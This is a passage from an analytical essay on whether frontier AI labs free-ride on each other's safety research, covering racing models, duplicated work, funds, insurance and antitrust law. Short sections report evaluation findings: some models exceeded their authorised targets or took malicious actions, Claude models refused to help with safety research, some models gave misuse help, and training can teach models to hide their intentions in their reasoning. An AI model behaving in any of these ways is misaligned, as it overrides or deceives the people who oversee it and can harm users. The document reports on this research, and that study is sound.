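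Concern for reputation partly counteracts the incentive to free-ride. Trout expects a serious AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, and compares it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A careful lab therefore has a selfish reason to help a careless competitor avoid accidents. The careless lab, however, has less reason to prevent an accident because others will bear some of the damage.

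The hope of private gain can also lead a company to keep its safety methods secret. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies developing self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. An AI lab whose agents are unusually reliable might keep its methods secret for the same reason, in which case it would invest heavily in safety research while contributing little that its rivals could use.

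### A model of racing labs

Even if labs share their safety research, they may use the extra safety to go faster. The economist Li Gan studies this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a future period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It makes four main assumptions:

1. Each of three labs divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses one share for capability research that it keeps throughout.
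2. The danger rises as models become more capable and as they improve faster, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. Delay therefore gives a lab more time to learn, but also means more months of running dangerous models.
3. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.
4. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B and one of them wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

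Each lab maximises the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the sum of B and its expected prize, with a small discount for finishing later. In the baseline, the labs use half of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. These numbers are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a lead so that the labs would choose to use half of their computing power for capability research.

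The model explains why labs would choose such a pace. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. Three labs choosing a common pace would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize, and another 0.005 from each lab counting only its own third of the danger. At the common pace, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is about 6%.

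As Olson would have expected, the risk in this model rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. With each additional lab, the others take a smaller share of the danger into account and have one more rival to win the prize from.

Gan then supposes that safety research becomes more productive for every lab, yielding 25% more knowledge each month. If the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, so the risk falls only to 66%.

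| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old pace | Capability share labs choose | Risk at the new pace | Safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | none |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Twice | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% | 29% |

The labs speed up because another month of delay would now remove less danger. Similarly, if a rule makes every lab double its safety share to 10%, they raise their capability share to 59%, and the risk falls to 67.5%. In each case the labs lose part of the gain but still end up safer than before.

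### Giving safety results to rivals

Gan does not model a lab that gives its safety results away, but the figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose lab A discovers how to make safety research 25% more productive. If A keeps this secret and no lab changes pace, only A's models become safer, and the overall risk is about 72%. If A publishes, its two rivals' models become safer too. Even if the rivals also speed up to a 61% capability share while A stays at 50%, the overall risk is lower, at about 65%.

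The rivals now finish about a month before A, which lowers A's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%. But A is more likely to survive and benefit from what it wins. On these assumptions, even a selfish lab should publish, because doing so raises the expected value of its business and the prize by 19%, from about 0.57B to 0.68B.

That conclusion depends on how dangerous the labs think the race is. If there is no catastrophe, A can expect to end up with about 3% less because its rivals move faster. If the total risk of catastrophe were only 2%, removing all of it would not make up for that loss. A would also lose more if its finding made the rivals' models more capable. If they gained a lead of about eight months, A would be no better off than if it had kept the finding secret, even before counting any danger from their faster progress.

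The model provides evidence about racing, but only indirect evidence about free-riding. It fixes how much safety research the rivals do, so it cannot show whether they would do less after receiving A's. It also gives labs no income from customers during the race. Gan notes that a lab free to choose its safety share would therefore move computing power from customers to safety, whereas a real company has to serve customers and pay wages.

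Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if all of them published every capability finding at once, because nobody could get ahead. But if a lab publishes only its safety work, its rivals still have a reason to speed up, because they are still competing for the prize.

### What labs spend, publish and withhold

There is little public evidence on how much labs spend on safety research. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption, not an estimate of any company's budget. Budgets would be hard to compare even if every lab published them, because one company might count training a model on people's ratings as safety research and another as product development. The number of papers a lab publishes is also a poor measure of its spending, since the automated experiments by Chen and colleagues show that some useful studies now cost very little.

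Labs do publish work that their competitors can use. In 2025 OpenAI warned that some kinds of training can teach models to hide their intentions in their written reasoning, and researchers from several companies then jointly warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor that reasoning. Google DeepMind published a long account of its approach to making advanced AI safe. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers released the code for an interpretability tool and for automated alignment research. A lab that wanted only to benefit from others' work would have no reason to publish its own, unless it gained more from the publicity than from keeping the work secret.

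Labs also hold back some research. Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder to get papers approved for publication. Former researchers told them that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished.

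Neither account shows how much important safety research goes unpublished. The embargo covered generative AI in general, and OpenAI's unpublished work may include small improvements that nobody had time to write up. Both accounts are also more than a year old. But they do establish that a lab's published papers can be a poor guide to how much research it does, so outsiders could wrongly assume that a lab that publishes little is doing little research.

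A lab may have good reason to withhold research that could make anyone's models more capable. It may also have good reason to withhold details of how to defeat a safeguard, at least until companies have fixed it. But a lab can cite these dangers when its real concern is commercial. One test is whether it will share the work with a government institute or another lab that has agreed to keep it confidential. A lab worried only about misuse should often agree, while one protecting its lead would probably refuse. Danger is also a weak excuse for withholding results that are merely embarrassing, such as a finding that a popular model often misleads its users.

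A lab that reads everything its competitors publish but releases nothing they can use may be free-riding, even if it works hard on safety. Its research may make its own users safer, but it does nothing for users of other models.

### Free-riding or a division of labour?

Suppose OpenAI publishes a good method for detecting deception, and Google then moves its researchers from deception to the security of AI agents. Google has contributed less to one problem, but the two companies together may now cover more safety problems. If Google had moved the researchers to advertising instead, it would look much more like a free-rider. Changes in a lab's other safety work are therefore at least as informative about free-riding as changes in the work its rival has replaced.

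| Explanation | Lab's work on the problem its rival solved | Lab's other safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Falls | Does not rise to replace it |
| Division of labour | Falls | Rises, especially on neglected problems |
| Matching what others give | Holds steady or rises | May also rise |
| Following its own products' needs | Changes only if its products need less of it | Changes only if its products need more of it |

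To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many staff and how much computing power each lab gives to each problem, before and after a rival publishes. They could then compare labs that could use the new method with labs that could not, much as Irwin and Klenow compared members of SEMATECH with other chip firms. Total budgets would not be enough, because a lab that stopped duplicating work might cut its budget by the same amount as a lab that stopped contributing. Internal planning documents would help show whether a lab had relied on its rival or lost interest.

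The public evidence doesn't show labs dividing safety research by agreement. The two overlapping studies of neurons, for instance, suggest that nobody had assigned that question to either team. The evidence also doesn't establish that any frontier lab cut its safety research because a rival was doing plenty. Most likely, labs mainly study what their own models and products require, publish some of it for safety or reputation, and use whatever others release. This isn't simple free-riding, but without a plan to cover every important problem, it could easily leave gaps where no company sees a benefit to itself.

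Even a clear case of free-riding in the economists' sense would not settle whether the lab had done wrong, because the strong thesis and the rival view disagree about that. On both views, though, a lab may not cut its safety research when a competitor's method plainly fails on the lab's own models. Cutting research in that situation would be much stronger evidence of free-riding than a smaller safety budget.

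## When duplicated safety research is waste and when it is a check

In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is always enough, so the extra volunteers in the experiments gave up their money for nothing. But research often fails, so it can be worth paying for a second lab to attempt the same safety problem, or for someone to check a result the first lab believes it has.

### What each extra attempt adds

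Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, so one lab's failure doesn't change another's chances. All n attempts fail with probability 0.7ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ. An extra attempt helps only if all the others fail, so the nth attempt adds 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ to the probability that at least one succeeds.

It is generous to assume that labs succeed or fail independently, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Suppose instead that they all use the same method, which has a 40% chance of being useless for this problem, and that if it isn't useless, each lab has a 50% chance of success. One lab still has a 30% chance of success, but adding more labs can't raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 60%.

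| Attempts | Independent: chance of success | Gain (points) | Shared method: chance of success | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 51% | 21 | 45% | 15 |
| 3 | 66% | 14.7 | 52.5% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 76% | 10.3 | 56% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 83% | 7.2 | 58% | 1.9 |

If a solution is worth $100 million to the public and each attempt costs $10 million, four attempts are worth making if they are independent, but only two if they share a method.

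### Four things called duplication

A lab may repeat work because a competitor kept its results secret. If lab A learned last year that a training method makes models deceptive and told nobody, lab B may spend six months learning the same thing. Even if A had good reasons for secrecy, B's six months are wasted unless both labs eventually publish. The repeated work then has some value as a check, since neither lab could have copied the other.

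Two labs may also race to get the same result with the same method. Suppose each would finish at a random time between 6 and 18 months from now. One lab alone would take 12 months on average, while the faster of two would take 10. If the slower lab stops when the faster one finishes, the race uses 20 months of work instead of 12 to get the result two months sooner. That could be worthwhile just before the release of a dangerous model, but it would usually be a poor use of scarce researchers. A lab in a race also has a reason to publish before it has checked its work.

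Labs waste much less effort when they pursue the same goal by different methods. One might look for deception in a model's chain of thought while another studies its neurons for the same purpose. If one method proves useless, the other may still work, and a single success might be enough.

Replication tests whether a published finding is right. Suppose a finding is as likely to be true as false, and a study supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One favourable study raises the probability that the finding is true to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. But if the second study has a flaw that guarantees the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 80%.

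### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

The classic argument for trying different approaches comes from the philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. The best choice for one scientist may not be the best for the scientific community. If every scientist chooses the most promising approach, nobody tries the second-best one. The community might do better if a few people worked on the second-best approach, because one more person adds little to an approach that already has many.

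The same holds for labs. Call the shared method from the table approach A. Suppose approach B has a 50% chance of being useless, independently of A, and that each lab using it succeeds half the time if it isn't. A lone lab then has a 30% chance with A and 25% with B. Four labs could divide themselves in five ways:

| Labs on A | Labs on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56% |
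| 3 | 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 2 | 66% |
| 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 0 | 4 | 47% |

Kitcher also argued that a desire for personal credit can push scientists towards a better division. Suppose the labs that succeed share the credit equally. If all four work on A, each can expect 14% of the credit, but a lab that moves to B can expect 17%. If a second lab then followed, its expected credit would fall slightly. Three labs therefore stay on A and one works on B, which is close to the best division.

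*Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and several later ones, argues that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences among the researchers. Four labs with similar staff and habits may therefore provide less variety than their number suggests.

One large lab could put a team on each approach, so none of this refutes the strong thesis. But the same managers would control both teams and might close the less promising one if money ran short.

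### When outsiders test a lab's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), the two labs used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, excessive agreement with users and willingness to help with misuse. No model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most reliably, but the company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

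VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models, including o4-mini, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. This is compatible with the other o4-mini result, because a model may resist tricks and still be too helpful when someone asks openly.

The exchange gave each company the results of tests that a competitor had thought worth running. It also gave the public an assessment from a company with no reason to rate the models it tested too favorably. But the models were already on the market, so the exchange came too late to affect their release.

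A check before release can lead the developer to change the model. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness in one layer of the model's safeguards. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards intended for the public had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a backup safeguard.

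Outsiders may also ask questions that a lab's own tests leave out. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulations in which it was unclear whether Astra was allowed to use the internet. In some of these, Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time. Both results can be correct, but anyone who knew only OpenAI's would have been too confident in Astra.

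Testers sometimes find a problem they weren't looking for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

### What later studies added to the neuron findings

Interpretability research shows that labs can share a mistake for years. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an influential example that seemed to show a network storing the concept of a car in neurons for dogs. They never showed a second example, and Cammarata knows of nobody else who has published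 one.

Later work at two labs seemed to confirm that neurons were unreadable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how easy neurons in a small model were to understand, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Using better tools on a newer model, and counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% have one main job. If that is right, the two labs' agreement in 2023 was weak evidence about neural networks in general, because both had used poor tools.

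Not everyone accepted the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

The technical paper by Tigges and colleagues provided more evidence in November, but Cammarata co-wrote it, so it was not an independent check. Another group had already reached a related result in January. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to separate a model's concepts.

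Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic did more than repeat Goodfire's work. They found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model, and that facts are spread over many neurons but remain readable.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods in the study, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seem only to hide it. If Anthropic had skipped the subject because of Goodfire's work, other labs might still be relying on those methods.

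The blogger inneratom-ai (2026) then tested how far one of Goodfire's results extends. Tigges and colleagues had switched off all but the most active 7.8% of certain neurons in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each token (a word or part of a word), so larger models give a person more to understand even though they are sparser.

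All this evidence comes from models that outsiders can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on closed models with secret designs.

### How well experts judge safety proposals

A lab deciding whether to leave a problem to a competitor may have only the competitor's plans to judge by, and experts may not agree about such plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

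The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall agreement did not improve, but it was 68% for judgments that researchers were strongly confident in after the discussion. Baig and colleagues built their final test from 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. They estimate that experts agree on 77% of these pairs. A more common measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of them.

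Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Fable 5 matched them 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions. When the proposals answered the same question, models tended to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

About 23% of the experts' disagreements arose from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% arose because they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% somebody had misread the proposal. Ten researchers are a small sample, and experts may agree more about finished results than about plans. Still, if experts disagree this much, a lab should not be confident that a competitor's plans will solve a problem, and it is risky for every lab to back the same proposal.

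AI models do better at research when they can measure their success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and 24 human experts designed experiments for fixed research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Models like this could make replication much cheaper. But if every lab used the same model to check its results, all the checks could miss the same errors.

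### Relying on work that a lab cannot check

Al-Mawardi's disqualified scholars could not release others from the duty to study, because nobody could rely on their opinions. A safety result that nobody outside the lab can check raises a similar problem, even if the lab is honest.

Requiring every lab to check everything would go too far. Chemists don't repeat every measurement they use, and one lab's research would save the others little work if they all had to redo it. A few independent checks of a result may be enough for all the labs.

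Suppose a published safety method has a 10% chance of being faulty, and relying on a faulty method would cause $50 million of harm. A check costs $1 million, catches 80% of faults and never rejects a sound method. The first check prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth making. If the method passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%, and a second check would prevent only about $0.9 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. Once one competent outsider has checked the method, the other labs can reasonably rely on it, though each must still find out whether it works on its own models.

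Checking is therefore a sufficiency duty too, but the lab that produced the result cannot discharge it, because its own check might repeat its original mistake. This is a problem for the strong thesis, since one lab can do all the original research, but somebody else has to check the important results before the remaining labs are excused.

An outside organization that doesn't compete with the lab can check its research, even if the lab keeps some of it secret. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which it would be unlikely to give to the public. If a trusted outsider confirms a secret result and can describe what it tested, other labs have much better grounds for relying on that result than the first lab's word alone.

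Without any such check, how far a lab can reasonably rely on a rival depends on what the rival claims. If Google warned that a training method makes models deceptive, OpenAI could avoid that method until it knew more, often without giving up much. If Google instead announced that it had solved deception with a secret method, OpenAI would take a much greater risk by closing its own project. Even if the announcement later proved true, OpenAI would have stopped without good grounds.

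## How the work could be divided among labs

A lab can leave a problem to a competitor much more safely if the two have settled beforehand who will do what. A sufficiency duty requires only that somebody do the work, so every lab can know about the duty without knowing its own part in it. One lab can take on a task by making a public pledge, or several can divide the work by agreement or through a shared fund. An insurer or a government could also assign the tasks. These methods differ in who pays and in how easily outsiders can see that a lab has failed to do its share.

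| Way of assigning | Who pays | Sign of a default | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's pledge | That lab | It misses a target it published | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Agreement among labs | Each lab, for its own task | A lab misses its task, though perhaps only the others know | Duplication and diffusion |
| Shared fund | Contributors | An unpaid contribution | Duplication, and free-riding if members must pay |
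| Insurance | Labs, through premiums | The insurer raises a lab's premium or refuses cover | Free-riding |
| Government | Taxpayers or labs | A breach of the law | All three, if the government enforces it |

### Pledges by one lab

A lab can make a pledge without anyone else's consent. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are for safety research on models that anyone can download. One suggested project is to test whether training can make a model better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them.

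Competitors can rely on a lab's pledge only if it is specific. A promise to take deception by AI models seriously is too vague for anyone to tell whether the lab has broken it. If the lab promises to publish a detection method by June and test it on three companies' models, its competitors know that someone is working on the problem, and in July they know whether they need to take over. But the lab that makes the pledge has to do all the work, so a pledge doesn't stop the others from free-riding.

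The lab can also change its priorities. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

### Agreements and the September 2026 talks

Labs could agree to assign each problem to one lab. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to study deception, the security of agents and hidden reasoning. Each lab leads on a different problem with ten researchers and assigns two more to check another lab's results. The three labs then need 36 researchers, rather than the 90 they would need if each put ten on every problem. Every result still gets an outside check, and everyone knows which lab to ask if a result is missing. Clear responsibility also helped the teams of AI agents that had a safety lead.

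Dividing the work among labs makes free-riding harder to prevent. A lab might volunteer for the problem that matters most to its own products, or put its weakest researchers on the shared task. If the labs report only to one another, the public won't find out.

Frontier labs have talked about safety but have not announced a division of research like this. On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports no concrete agreement from these talks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

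The clearest commitments that month came from companies acting separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also hoped the leading labs would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but these were only proposals.

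Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards body that might start work by early 2027. Such a body could set standards without deciding which lab does which research. The White House Accord, which six companies signed at the end of September, likewise concerns safety controls and audits.

### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

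The labs already have a joint industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether a member contributes as much as it receives.

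The Frontier Model Forum has drawn up a common framework for jailbreaks and is inviting public comments on it until 21 December 2026. A framework like this can reduce duplication, because labs that describe jailbreaks in the same way can compare their results more easily.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, the closest thing the labs have to a shared research budget. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund started in late 2023 and has had just over $10 million in total. The money came from the four founding companies and from donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. In December 2025 the fund announced new grants for projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists two rounds of grants so far. The Forum took over management of the fund after the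 previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

A fund reduces duplication because one committee can compare all the proposals, and it can pay universities to study problems that no company finds profitable. But this fund has only $10 million, while SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, spent about $200 million a year. SEMATECH also had a formula for what each member owed. If frontier labs paid 1% of their revenue into a fund, a company with revenue of $20 billion would owe $200 million, and anyone could see whether it had paid. Without such a formula, a company can give very little without breaking any commitment.

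Money also can't replace access to unreleased models, which only the labs can give. A lab that pays $10 million into the fund might also cut its own safety budget by the same amount, in which case the fund would move research around without adding any.

### Insurance that pays for research

An insurer has a financial reason to fund safety research if the research reduces its claims. Suppose again that a way to detect deception costs $50 million to develop and would save each of four labs $30 million in damages. No lab would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all four would save $120 million in claims, so it would gain by paying for the research and giving the method to every lab.

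This works best if there is a single insurer. If four insurers covered one lab each, each would save only $30 million and would have the same reason to wait as the labs do. Trout recommends that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), cover a few major developers against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout doubts that companies would set one up on their own, so a law would have to make them buy the insurance. The law would also bar them from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

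Labs would pay through their premiums. If the insurer inspected them and charged careless ones more, a lab's share would depend partly on how much danger it created. An insurer can also refuse cover. If the law requires insurance, a lab that loses its cover would have to stop work or find another insurer, which is a much stronger penalty than embarrassment over a missed pledge.

But insurance can make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout's argument depends on insurers doing enough inspection, pricing and research to outweigh this effect. Insurers sometimes fail to do this, for instance by underpricing to win customers, or by rewarding companies for superficial compliance. AI risk would be especially hard to price, since insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base estimates on. An insurer that pays at most $10 billion also has no financial reason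 to care whether an accident causes $20 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

### Amodei's proposals and allocation by government

A government can order a lab to do something and punish it for refusing. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders, and independent evaluators working inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

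The assessments, tests and evaluators would help people find out what a lab's models can do and how the lab handles them. The waiting period and the power to block training would limit development. A lab could obey all these rules without doing any general safety research. The waiting period would give researchers more time, but the outline doesn't require the lab to spend it on safety.

Embedded evaluators could still make it much easier to see when a lab fails to carry out a research task it is responsible for. They could notice that a lab had moved half its deception researchers to a product team, which its publications might not show for a year. The evaluators would need permission to report this publicly, and the lab must not be able to revoke their access because it dislikes a report. Under a voluntary commitment like Anthropic's, the company decides whether to grant that permission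 and protect that access, but a law could require both.

A government could also assign general research by requiring each large lab to spend 1% of its revenue on problems from a public list or pay the same amount to a research agency. Labs that did no research would then have to pay, and the agency could see which problems nobody had chosen. However, the agency might choose the wrong problems, since even experts often disagree about which safety proposals are worth pursuing. The United States also shows little sign of doing this soon. Claims Journal reported in September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

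### What US competition law already permits

Competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or divide a market. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Joint research carries fairly little antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and their members are liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, and that well-designed safety projects could qualify. A separate 2015 law lets companies share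 information about cyber threats.

If labs divide up safety research, an agreement that Google will lead research on deception is easier to defend than one that forbids OpenAI to study it, because a ban restricts what a competitor may research. The ban would also be bad for safety, since OpenAI might notice something Google missed.

Agreements to limit development are much riskier legally. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a lab may pause on its own, but a court could treat a formal pact to pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal whatever the reason. Notifying one another, checking compliance and punishing defectors would make such a pact more effective but would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument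 that competitive bidding would endanger the public. If a statute required labs to pause, most of the legal problem would disappear, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

Even a small legal risk can discourage cooperation. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, though they have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Labs can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation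 Legal* that a state government can also authorise labs to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions from antitrust law:

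- Companies could share information and assistance, including staff, hardware and data, to study or reduce certain AI security risks.
- They could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

The risks include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, theft of AI by certain foreign countries, and models that evade human control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way likely to lead to one of these dangers.

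To use either exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for the security purpose. Companies that receive help would need internal controls to keep that help from being used for other purposes. The exemption for sharing would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market. The government could ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the listed risks overall.

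Two labs could therefore lend each other researchers to study how models evade monitoring. A joint project on models that flatter their users would probably fall outside the exemption unless the labs could link it to one of the listed dangers. A method that made models both safer and more profitable might also fail the purpose test. The labs could still do such work under the existing research law.

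The bill would allow labs to cooperate but not require them to, so it would not assign the duty to do research to any lab. The Justice Department would see the notices about agreed limits, but the public would not, so outsiders could not use them to check whether a lab had held back what it promised to.

The bill's sponsors argue that legal uncertainty discourages labs from assessing threats, testing models and building safeguards together, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's summary of the bill (2026). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, also argue that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but its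 inclusion in that bill did not make it law.

### Whether cooperation would entrench the leaders

Critics fear that the largest labs would use safety to protect themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, wrote that Amodei's plan looked like a way for "market-dominant" labs to write the rules for everyone, according to Mills. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

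In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that an antitrust exemption would let them form a cartel. She says governments should instead strengthen ordinary liability, private lawsuits, whistleblower protection and enforcement by the states, so that an industry that won over the federal government would still have to answer to other enforcers. She points out that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

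OpenAI replies in part that it isn't asking for what the critics oppose. Lehane said that the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and pointed out that airlines have long done so. Altman agreed that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Mills quotes Amodei as asking only for the government to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360 describes a much broader request by AI companies, for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. These accounts are easier to reconcile if research is separated from limits on development. Labs can already do much of the research together, but they could face serious legal trouble for agreeing to slow down.

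Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption from antitrust law but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought it would be better to regulate AI in advance, since the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

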